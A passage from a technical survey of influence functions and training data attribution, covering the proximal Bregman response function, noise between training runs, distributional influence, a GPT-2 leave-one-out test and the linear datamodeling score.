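The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of cold-start and warm-start retraining. If the loss has a single minimum, both runs end there and the gap is zero. Otherwise they can end in different places. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples, one of which requires $a + b = 4$ and the other $a - b = 2$. Training ends at $(3, 1)$. If we then remove the example about $a - b$, a warm start from $(3, 1)$ already fits the remaining example, so the parameters don't change and $a - b$ is still 2. A cold start from $(0, 0)$ goes to the nearest point that fits, $(2, 2)$, where $a - b$ is 0.

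The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which penalizes moving away from the trained parameters. Bae and colleagues point out that stopping early has a similar effect, so one can think of the damped version as a warm start with a limited number of steps.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Much of the parameter change from further training would then occur even if the example were kept, and the influence formula leaves this change out.

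The *linearization error* comes from using the initial slope for the whole step. It was the only error in the example of the mean of four numbers. The *solver error* comes from inverting the curvature matrix inexactly, with LiSSA or another method. Stopping LiSSA early, for example, acts like extra damping.

Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for linearization and the solver, because only these make the result differ from the quantity the formula is meant to approximate. They call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence differences "gaps" because each separates the correct answers to two different questions. For example, retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished model are separate, well-defined experiments. They even argue that the non-convergence gap counts in favour of influence functions, since a user who asks about one example is not interested in the effect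 of longer training.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Crossing all three gaps leads to the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $f(\theta, x_i)$ the model's output on training input $x_i$. The PBRF is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

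with $\epsilon = 1/N$ for the removal of one example.

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training set. $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*. If $L_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the model's output is $y$, then

$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s),$$

which is the height of the loss at the new output above the tangent drawn at the old one. For half the squared error, this is just $\tfrac12 (y - y^s)^2$. For the usual classification loss, minimising it amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the real labels.

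The middle term has a minus sign, so minimising the expression raises the loss on $z_m$. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$. The PBRF therefore describes a model that does worse on one example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

When $\epsilon = 0$, the best solution is $\theta^s$ even if training had not finished, which gives the derivation the minimum it needs. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ omits part of the curvature of the training loss, but it is the entire curvature of the first term at $\theta^s$, because the slope of $D_i$ with respect to the output is zero there. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, the damped Gauss-Newton formula is therefore the exact influence function of the PBRF. The formula gives the PBRF's slope at $\epsilon = 0$, which leaves the question of how well that slope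 predicts a full step of $1/N$.

Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how these quantities differ. Suppose training stopped at $\theta = 3$, short of the mean of 4. Retraining to the end without the 10 gives $\theta = 2$, a net change of $-1$. This change combines $+1$ from finishing the training on all four numbers with $-2$ from removing the 10.

At $\theta = 3$, the slope of the loss on the 10 is $3 - 10 = -7$, so the influence formula gives $\tfrac14 \times (-7) = -1.75$. The undamped PBRF minimises $\tfrac12(\theta - 3)^2 - \tfrac18(\theta - 10)^2$, which gives $\theta = \tfrac23$, a shift of about $-2.33$. This is the result of treating the data as four 3s, then subtracting 10 from their sum and 1 from their count, since $(12 - 10)/3 = \tfrac23$.

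Retraining gives $-1$, the removal alone gives $-2$, the PBRF gives $-2.33$ and the formula gives $-1.75$. The PBRF's change is larger in magnitude than that of the removal alone because the 10 has a larger gradient for a model at 3 than for one at 4.

With 10,000 numbers that also have a mean of 4, the formula and the PBRF agree almost perfectly, at $-0.0007$. The effect of the removal alone is $-0.0006$, so both are about a sixth too large in magnitude. But finishing the training still adds $1$, more than a thousand times the effect of the removal. Anyone who compared the formula with the net result of retraining would think it had failed completely.

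Damping changes both the target and the estimate. In the four-number example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the PBRF shift falls to $-1.4$ and the formula's estimate to $-1.17$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, often to keep the solver stable, and few users have a question about their data that requires a particular value.

### How closely the scores match the PBRF

Bae and colleagues trained a range of models and deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples from each, one at a time. For each deletion, they ran every stage between retraining and the formula, continuing training for half the original number of epochs. The cold-start runs used the original initialization and kept the original data order for the length of the original run. They measured each part of the mismatch as the average distance between the outputs of the two models it separates.

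For logistic regression, all five parts rounded to zero at three decimal places. The table gives results for some of the networks. The transformer is a two-layer language model trained on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
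| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps account for nearly all of the mismatch. Even for the transformer, which has by far the largest linearization and solver errors, those errors together equal about 6 percent of the gaps.

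These are absolute distances, though, which make the formula look better than it is. Deleting one of about 6,000 images hardly changes the PBRF, so a method that always predicted no change would also have a small error. Correlations are a harder test because a method must distinguish one deletion from another to do well. The next table compares the predicted changes in test loss on MNIST with the changes measured in three ways. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the rank correlation.

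| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The Pearson correlation with the PBRF is between 0.81 and 0.99, while the correlations with retraining are near zero or erratic. With only 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is indistinguishable from zero, and most of the retraining results fall in that range. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.93 but the rank correlation is 0.52, which suggests that the formula estimated a few large effects well and put many of the small ones in the wrong order.

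The PBRF's advantage is partly that it can be measured with much less noise. At $\theta^s$, the first term has zero gradient on each individual training example, so the order of the examples adds almost no randomness at the start. Ordinary retraining lacks this property, and its noise lowers its correlation with any predictor, however good. The table therefore shows that the formula tracks the PBRF, but not how well it would track noise-free retraining.

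In an experiment in their paper's appendix, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once on all the data and once without the example whose influence was being estimated. They measured the effect of removing the example as the difference between the resulting parameters. For multilayer perceptrons on four datasets, the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates (here using the true Hessian) was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for plain warm-start retraining and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. This is some of the most useful evidence in the paper, because readers are more likely to care about the difference between two ordinary training runs than about a Bregman divergence. It also suggests that further training did more than add the same constant to every measured change in loss. Koh and Liang had argued that such a constant would be harmless.

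Two of these findings clash with those of Basu and colleagues, who saw little difference between warm and cold starts. Here, the warm-start gap is often the largest of the five parts. Bae and colleagues attribute the disagreement to earlier studies using strong regularisation or training to convergence, which shrinks the warm-start and non-convergence gaps but differs from ordinary practice. Run-to-run noise probably also inflates the warm-start gap, since two runs can produce different outputs even when no training data is removed.

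The two papers also report different results on depth. Bae and colleagues varied a perceptron on MNIST from 1 layer to 15 and saw no strong relationship between depth and the size of any part of the gap between the scores and retraining. Basu and colleagues had seen correlations fall steeply with depth on Iris. These results are compatible because Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs, which can stay the same while the ranking of individual examples gets worse. Both papers find that more weight decay brings the scores closer to retraining.

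### Predictions that fade as training continues

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions to find the cause of the mismatch, and concluded that four can be repaired.

One assumption is convexity, but the formula provably needs only an invertible Hessian to be meaningful locally. If the trained parameters are a stationary point of the loss (a point with zero slope), the slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula gives the correct initial direction towards it. The theorem does not guarantee that retraining will reach that point.

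Influence functions also assume that the Hessian can be inverted safely. In their ResNet, the most negative curvature was about $-5$, and the regularisation, on the order of 0.0001, was far too weak to compensate. To fix this, they keep only the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative, and hold the parameters fixed along the rest.

Two more assumptions concern the path of training. The Hessian formula ignores the path entirely. TracIn follows it, but adds up the steps as though each one had no effect on those after it. In reality, a small change at one step alters every later step. Let $\delta_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ respond when example $z_m$ loses weight. For plain gradient descent,

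$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \delta_t + \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ the Hessian of the loss at that step, and $g_t$ the gradient on $z_m$ if the step uses it. TracIn omits the $H_t$ term.

That term makes a small difference between two runs shrink in directions of positive curvature, as long as the learning rate is not too large, and grow in directions of negative curvature. With a curvature of $-5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the difference would grow by half at each step, reaching about 58 times its original size after ten steps if the curvature stayed the same.

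The remaining assumption is that the final parameters respond in proportion to the weight taken from the example. Schioppa and colleagues single this one out as the real problem. They prove that the distance between the original and reweighted runs is at most

$$C\epsilon \sum_{s} \eta_s \Big(1 + \exp\big(2A \sum_{s} \eta_s\big)\Big),$$

where $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradients and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradients can change with the parameters. The bound grows exponentially with the total learning rate. An upper bound can't show that runs really do separate, however. The same bound holds for the mean of four numbers, where the two runs settle at a fixed distance from each other.

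The case therefore depends on their experiments. They used BERT, a language model, trained to classify sentence sentiment, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. From a saved checkpoint, they continued training with 16 examples given extra weight, keeping the data order and all other random choices the same. The parameters did separate exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The growth rate also depended on how much extra weight the examples had. A response proportional to the weight would have grown at the same rate for every weight, so this is fairly direct evidence that the linear approximation broke down.

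They then tested the scores on 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They reduced the weight of each training example in turn and continued training. At every step, they compared the test losses with those of an otherwise identical run that kept every example's original weight. They repeated the experiment nine times. For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the actual differences in loss was high after a few steps but soon dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high (it peaked at 0.3 for TracIn) and declined more slowly.

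The non-convergence gap cannot explain this decline, since both runs in each pair trained for equally long, and neither can random differences in data order. The scores described what happened just after the change in weights, but the two runs then grew too far apart for a description of their starting point to be useful. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning on a reweighted loss, and that testing them against full retraining is a mistake. They also show that a few such fine-tuning steps on influential examples can correct some of a model's errors.

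The result also depends on the solver. With conjugate gradient, the correlation for the Hessian-based scores stayed near zero from the beginning, because the method requires positive curvature. Conjugate residual, a similar method without that requirement, recovered the early predictive power. Bae and colleagues found only small solver errors, but they mostly used the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature.

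Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, found a different pattern. They also continued training with and without single examples, but averaged each measurement over 100 random data orders. Gradient similarity matched the measured effects well at first, then less well as training continued. Scores from conjugate gradient and LiSSA (on the Gauss-Newton Hessian) matched no worse with more training, and sometimes better, but never as well as gradient similarity had at its best.

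Averaging may explain some of the disagreement, if the differences between individual runs partly cancel out over many runs. But the steady results came mainly from small networks trained on tabular data. All the methods did much worse for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scores there arguably did not resemble the effects of further training at all.

### Which quantity should count

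By 2026 much of the literature had accepted that the repaired formula estimates something other than leave-one-out retraining. Barez and colleagues present the PBRF as a classical way to drop the unrealistic assumptions, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) defines it as what the summed scores of a group of examples approximate. Sindlinger and colleagues also accept that the target has changed, but see this as a reason to doubt that influence functions will work in language models.

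That doubt is reasonable, because people who attribute behaviour to training data usually want to know how a model would behave if it had never seen the data. A developer deciding whether to filter some documents out of the next training run needs to know how that run will turn out. The PBRF instead describes a model that learned from a document and was then made to do badly on it, with everything else held in place. What a model learns early can shape how it learns from later examples, and the PBRF preserves those later effects because it penalises any change to the other predictions.

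The difference can be large, as in the model with $a$ and $b$. At $(3, 1)$ the model fits the example about $a - b$ perfectly, so the slope of that example's loss is zero. The example's influence score is therefore zero for every query, and its PBRF shift is also exactly zero with any damping. The formula estimates the PBRF shift without error, but a model trained from the start without the example would have $a - b = 0$ instead of 2.

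Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions don't need the exact effect of retraining. Someone looking for influential or mislabelled examples needs a ranking that puts the right ones near the top. To test this, they gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20 percent of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, and influence functions did similarly well. But the only baseline was checking images at random, which is easy to beat. Measuring an example's effect on its own loss also barely tests whether the scores can connect a training example to a different query.

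Wei and colleagues reject the PBRF as a standard because its objective was tailored to resemble influence functions. The objection has force because the formula is by construction the PBRF's initial slope, and the two should therefore agree well for small steps. Wei and colleagues propose instead to measure how *sensitive* the finished model is to an example, by training it further with and without that example. Someone who downloads the model can do this, but can't rerun its training to measure how much the example *contributed* to it. The test uses the ordinary training loss and has a plain meaning, but it leaves open how long the further training should last, and that choice can change the ranking of the methods.

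Leave-one-out retraining would not give a single agreed target either. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that warm-start retraining may mostly measure the effect of extra training steps, and describes an alternative that averages the results of many cold-start retraining runs.

A proof can settle which quantity a formula estimates and, under some conditions, how large the error is. The link between the damped Gauss-Newton formula and the PBRF is a result of this kind, and no experiment on a larger model will overturn it. But no proof can show that the PBRF is what a user needs to know. A user choosing which documents to remove needs to know whether removing those with high scores changes the retrained model more than removing others. A high correlation with the PBRF is evidence of this only if the PBRF itself predicts the result of retraining.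 On MNIST, the formula tracked the PBRF closely but failed to track retraining.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, reads both Bae and colleagues and Schioppa and colleagues as showing that researchers must specify the target before they judge an approximation to it. Rege adds that even "retraining without the example" is ambiguous in reinforcement learning, where a model's own behaviour determines what data it collects next. Removing one early experience could mean replaying the rest of the recorded data without it, or letting the altered model collect new data. With a fixed dataset the two are the same. Rege constructs a simple problem, a choice between options with uncertain rewards, in which the same experience helps the final model under one definition and harms it under the other.

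## Repeated training runs and the problem of noise

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because each run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. Averaging over a test set hides most of the difference. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. But only 36.2 percent of the models classified one test image correctly, which gives a standard deviation of 48 percentage points for that image. Attribution usually concerns a single output, so the larger standard deviation is the relevant one.

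The effect of a training example is the difference between two distributions of the query's loss, one across many models trained with the example and the other across many models trained without it. A leave-one-out test that trains only one model each way compares a single random draw from each distribution, and the two draws can differ a lot even if the example has no effect.

### How many runs it takes to see one example

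Suppose that removing a document raises the mean loss on a query by $\delta = 0.001$, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent level, the number of runs needed with the document, and again without it, is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 39{,}000.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Measuring the effect of one document would take 78,000 runs. The effect of a single example is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so a dataset ten times as large would need a hundred times as many runs.

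Pairing the runs can reduce this number. Each model trained without the document gets a partner trained with it, from the same initial parameters and with the same data order. If the partners' losses have correlation $r$, the number of pairs needed is about $39{,}000 \times (1 - r)$, or 3,900 pairs when $r$ is 0.9 and 390 when it is 0.99. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) points out that only part of a seed's effect is the same for every version of the dataset. Pairing cancels that part, and the rest remains as noise.

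Paired and unpaired runs estimate the same shift when averaged over many seeds. A single pair with a fixed starting point and data order, as in the retraining checks of *MathaMAGICal* (2026), measures how one particular run would have turned out, not how a new run would turn out on average.

How much pairing helps depends on whether the partners stay close during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some point, copied it, slightly changed the parameters of one copy, and trained both on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight sent the copies to separate minima, with a region of higher loss between them. The same change made later had no such effect. Removing an example alters the parameters the first time training would have used it, and in a run from scratch this often happens during this early period. Partners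 can then end up almost as different as unrelated runs, and $r$ may be too low for pairing to help much.

Pairing is more promising for fine-tuning, since Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Stability varied greatly between tasks, though, and in some cases more pre-training made a language model less stable. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, whereas Schioppa and colleagues found that it did after they reweighted examples. The two experiments disturbed training in different ways, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

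### Noise in the measured effects and in the scores

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise for every pair of training and test images in two tiny datasets, one with 150 training images of three handwritten digits and one with 500 from CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network ten times with and ten times without each training image, and used the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair, they tested whether removing the training image had changed the test loss by more than chance would explain.

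With different initialisations, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, so for most pairs noise hid the effect. Keeping the initialisation fixed and varying only the batches lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.487. Initialisation was therefore the larger source of noise. These p-values are better for comparing settings than for judging any one of them. If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 means the test was too conservative. This is probably because the models with and without an image shared their initialisations, but the test computed its variance as if they were unrelated.

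Larger models were noisier. When only the batches varied, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. Basu and colleagues had found that influence estimates agreed less with single retraining runs as networks grew. Noise that increases with model size would produce the same trend even if the estimates were equally good at every size.

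Nguyen and colleagues also averaged each method's scores over the models. They report that no method's average scores, including those of influence functions, correlated with the average measured effects of leave-one-out retraining. This is a worse result than low correlations from single runs, but it is inconclusive because, with so few runs, the averages for most pairs were still mostly noise. The scores did agree with the effect of one additional training step on an example, which fits the view of Bae and colleagues that such scores describe a local change to the finished model.

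A few pairs had effects that stood out from the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for those. Attribution is meant to avoid retraining, so it would make little sense to retrain in order to find them. However, the pairs whose measured effects varied most between runs also tended to have the most variable influence scores. A user with several trained models could therefore treat disagreement between the models' scores as a warning, without retraining for each example.

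Influence scores can depend on the random order of the training data. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping the positions of two images between runs. The image that came first in one run had a high influence score in that run and a much lower score when it came later. Over repeated reshuffles, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (which compares randomly compressed gradients) each gave inconsistent sets of influential examples.

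Panda and colleagues argue that even the true average effect can't rank examples for every purpose. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but someone who will retrain once has more reason to delete the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

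They instead ask how easily one could tell from a model's behaviour whether its training data included the example. They prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this amounts to distinguishing two bell curves of equal width, so the distance between the curves in standard deviations is enough to rank examples. For the document in the calculation above, the distance would be $0.001/0.05 = 0.02$.

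Measuring that distance directly would take hundreds of retraining runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it using gradients from one run and an auxiliary model. Panda and colleagues tested it by adding 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The top 20 percent of f-INE's ranking contained over 60 percent of these instructions, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a variant of TracIn adapted to language models. f-INE's scores also varied less across three training runs.

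Stable scores can still be inaccurate. A word search, for example, returns the same ranking for every run because it ignores the model. Nguyen and colleagues call a normalised form of gradient similarity overconfident because its scores were far more stable than the effects they were supposed to estimate.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, starts from the randomness of training. It defines the *distributional influence* of an example as the difference between the distributions of some measurement, such as the loss on a query, over models trained with and without the example. One can measure this difference by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of rearrangement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

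The choice of statistic matters. In a small curve-fitting problem, they found that removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. On two real datasets, they ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8 percent on one dataset and 11 percent on the other, about what unrelated rankings would give.

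In this view, they write, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Their evidence is the experiment in which averaging over hundreds of seeds raised a leave-one-out correlation from near zero to almost 0.9. The network had about 34,000 parameters and predicted concrete strength from eight measurements. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on pairing them by seed.

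This is strong evidence that a method can estimate the average effect of removing an example and still appear useless in single runs. But the experiment used *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training, rather than an influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues provide a theorem linking the two methods, which they need to extend the conclusion to influence functions.

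### From unrolled differentiation to influence functions

Unrolled differentiation computes $\delta$, the response of the parameters to an example losing weight, by the recursion given earlier for plain gradient descent. Along a direction where the loss has curvature $\kappa$ and the example's gradient is $g$, each training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\delta$, on average, to

$$\delta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\kappa)\,\delta + \eta g.$$

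$\delta$ stops changing when it reaches $g/\kappa$, the value given by the influence function. In a flat direction, where $\kappa = 0$, $\delta$ does not tend towards any particular value and keeps whatever change it has accumulated.

The theorem extends this to neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. If a run converges to a local minimum, the response found by unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the run's history. The loss need not be convex or have a single minimum. If the run instead converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the response should grow without limit.

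The proof needs several assumptions. The table sets them against the way developers train large language models.

| Assumption | Large language models |
|---|---|
| The loss is smooth, with bounded curvature and bounded gradients | Plausible in the region that a run visits |
| The parameters and the response stay bounded | Plausible for the parameters, unknown for the response |
| The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite | No finite run does this exactly, and compute budgets end training early |
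| The run converges to a local minimum | Rarely, since developers usually stop while the loss is still falling |
| At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component in flat directions | Unknown, except for directions that leave the loss unchanged by symmetry |
| Any curvature that is not zero stays clear of zero | Doubtful, since trained networks tend to have many directions of almost zero curvature |
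| Near a minimum, training settles quickly and along a short path | Unknown |

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on independently drawn batches, so each example recurs throughout training. Language models usually train with the Adam optimiser and see each document only once or a few times. The theorem therefore doesn't cover large language models, though the main reason is that they aren't trained to convergence. Its conclusion could still be roughly true for them, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

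The same recursion shows how stopping early affects the response. If $\kappa$ and $g$ stay constant and the learning rates add up to $S$, the response at the end of training is about $(1 - e^{-\kappa S})\,g/\kappa$. When $\kappa S$ is large, this is close to the influence function's $g/\kappa$. When $\kappa S$ is small, the response is close to $S g$, the example's gradient scaled by $S$ with no curvature correction, and the undamped formula overestimates the response. Damping of $1/S$ is nearly right in both cases. So a damped influence function can reasonably estimate the response of an unfinished run, but only if the damping suits the length of training.

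The theorem also covers only slopes, and a slope can completely miss the effect of removing an example, as influence functions did in the earlier model with parameters $a$ and $b$. Unrolled differentiation misses it there too, because training to convergence ends at the same point as long as the example keeps any weight.

To check the theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two methods' predictions on the concrete data. The correlation rose during training to about 0.9 late in the run, and the predictions agreed more closely at smaller learning rates. The flat directions, which influence functions leave out, made almost no difference to the predictions.

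This experiment compares influence functions with unrolled differentiation, not with retraining. If unrolled differentiation correlated at 0.9 with both influence functions and the true average effects, for the same network and the same removals, influence functions would have to correlate with the true effects at 0.62 or more. That would be a respectable result, though it comes from a very small network and depends on whether the results of two experiments can be combined.

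Influence functions can also be derived from a second theorem, which does not follow the training run. It treats the final parameters as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which settings with lower loss are more probable. Removing a training example changes this distribution. In the limit where the distribution concentrates on the global minima, shifting each draw by its influence function approximates the changed distribution better than any other small smooth shift. A noisy version of gradient descent does sample from a Boltzmann distribution, which motivates the assumption, but nobody has shown that language model training comes close to the limit the theorem requires.

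Both theorems suggest training several models on the full data, then shifting each one by its own influence estimate to approximate a set of retrained models. On MNIST, this procedure correctly identified examples whose removal made the models agree more closely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found it less reliable for groups of examples, where only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well. They also note that EK-FAC can rank effects well but get their size wrong by a large factor, an error that would not show up in a correlation.

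### A leave-one-out test on GPT-2

The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) applies many of these lessons to influence functions in a language model. For each of 50 seeds, Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) once on all 1,024 Wikipedia sequences, then again leaving out each of 50 sequences in turn, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They had picked these 50 sequences at random before computing any scores.

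Li and colleagues gave all 51 models within a seed the same initial parameters and data order, and the training code used no dropout. When a sequence was left out, its batch had seven sequences instead of eight, so the other batches stayed the same. They averaged the measured effects over the 50 seeds and the influence scores over the 50 models trained on all the data.

They tested two methods, LoRIF and the older LoGRA, both of which apply the damped Gauss-Newton formula to compressed gradients. For each of 487 queries, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects across the 50 removals.

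| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

These results are better than the cold-start correlations of −0.08 to 0.12 that Bae and colleagues found for random removals from image networks, and they concern ordinary retraining, not the PBRF. They show that influence functions can partly predict the effect of removing a single random example from a language model's training data. But influence functions are still far too inaccurate to rank individual sequences reliably.

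The intervals are narrower than they should be, because they reflect only the choice of queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 removals, and a different 50 might have given a noticeably different average. The measured effects also contain some noise even after averaging over 50 seeds, so errors in the scores account for an unknown share of the shortfall from 1. One could estimate the noise by splitting the seeds into two halves and checking how well their measured effects agree. The methods' true accuracy would be close to 0.397 if the halves agreed almost perfectly, but could be much higher if they agreed poorly.

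### What a low correlation can prove

Vary and colleagues give a formula for how much noise lowers a correlation. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance of the true effects, and let $R$ be the number of runs averaged for each measurement. If the scores have a Pearson correlation of $\rho$ with the true average effects, the expected correlation with the measured ones is

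$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the ceiling, the highest correlation that even a perfect method could expect.

They estimated $\lambda$ by repeatedly training models on random halves of a dataset. The estimates were 3.43 for a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one run per measurement, the ceilings are 0.48, 0.92 and 0.85, respectively. The two fine-tuned models are less noisy, as expected from Kwok and colleagues' results.

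The ceiling is far lower when only one example is removed. If the effects of separate examples add up, the effects of random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images have about 12,500 times the variance of single-image effects. This would put $\lambda$ for single images at around 43,000 and the ceiling for single runs at 0.005. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take about 180,000 unpaired runs per image. The calculation is rough, and it doesn't apply to images chosen for their high scores, which may have much larger effects. For random images, though, a single-run correlation near zero would not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

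With two or more runs per measurement, one can estimate the noise and correct for it. Vary and colleagues found that this worked well for random halves. However, the correction is unreliable when almost all the variance is noise, because it estimates the variance of the true effects by subtracting the noise variance from a total that is nearly the same size. Vary and colleagues limited the correction so that it could at most double a correlation.

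A low correlation is therefore evidence against a method only when the noise is known to be low enough to allow a high one. Wei and colleagues' poor results for BERT and a ResNet come closer to this standard than most because they averaged over 100 data orders, but they did not report how much noise remained. Averaging also cannot remove errors that are the same in every run, such as the underestimates that Zhang and Zhang derived for wide networks with little regularisation.

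Even if the scores estimate average effects well, a low single-run correlation means that they poorly predict how removing one document will change the next model of a developer who will train it only once. The scores should be more useful for large groups of documents. If the effects add up, a thousand documents that each raise the mean loss by 0.001 would together raise it by about 1. That is 20 times the assumed standard deviation between runs and large enough to see in a single comparison.

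## Predicting the effect of removing groups of examples

The effect of removing many examples at once is much easier to distinguish from the noise between training runs than the effect of removing one. In the experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, every method's correlation with actual retraining results dropped sharply when only one example was removed. Most recent tests therefore remove groups, which is also closer to what developers do when they filter out thousands of documents.

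### The linear datamodeling score

The usual group test is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined as follows.

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Park and colleagues drew 100, each containing half of the data.
2. Train several models on each subset (they trained five) and average the models' outputs on the query.
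3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many queries, using the same retrained models, and average the results.

For one query $q$ and subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, this gives

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f_j(q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{z_i \in S_j} I(z_i, q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

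where $\bar f_j(q)$ is the average output of the models trained on $S_j$ and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. With the sign convention used so far, the output should be minus the loss, so that a helpful example raises it.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a small example. For a test value of 2, the influence scores of the four numbers are 6, 4, 2 and −12. The table shows four subsets of two numbers each. The predicted loss for each subset is the original loss of 2 minus a quarter of the subset's summed scores, and the actual loss comes from recomputing the mean from the subset.

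| Numbers kept | Sum of scores | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
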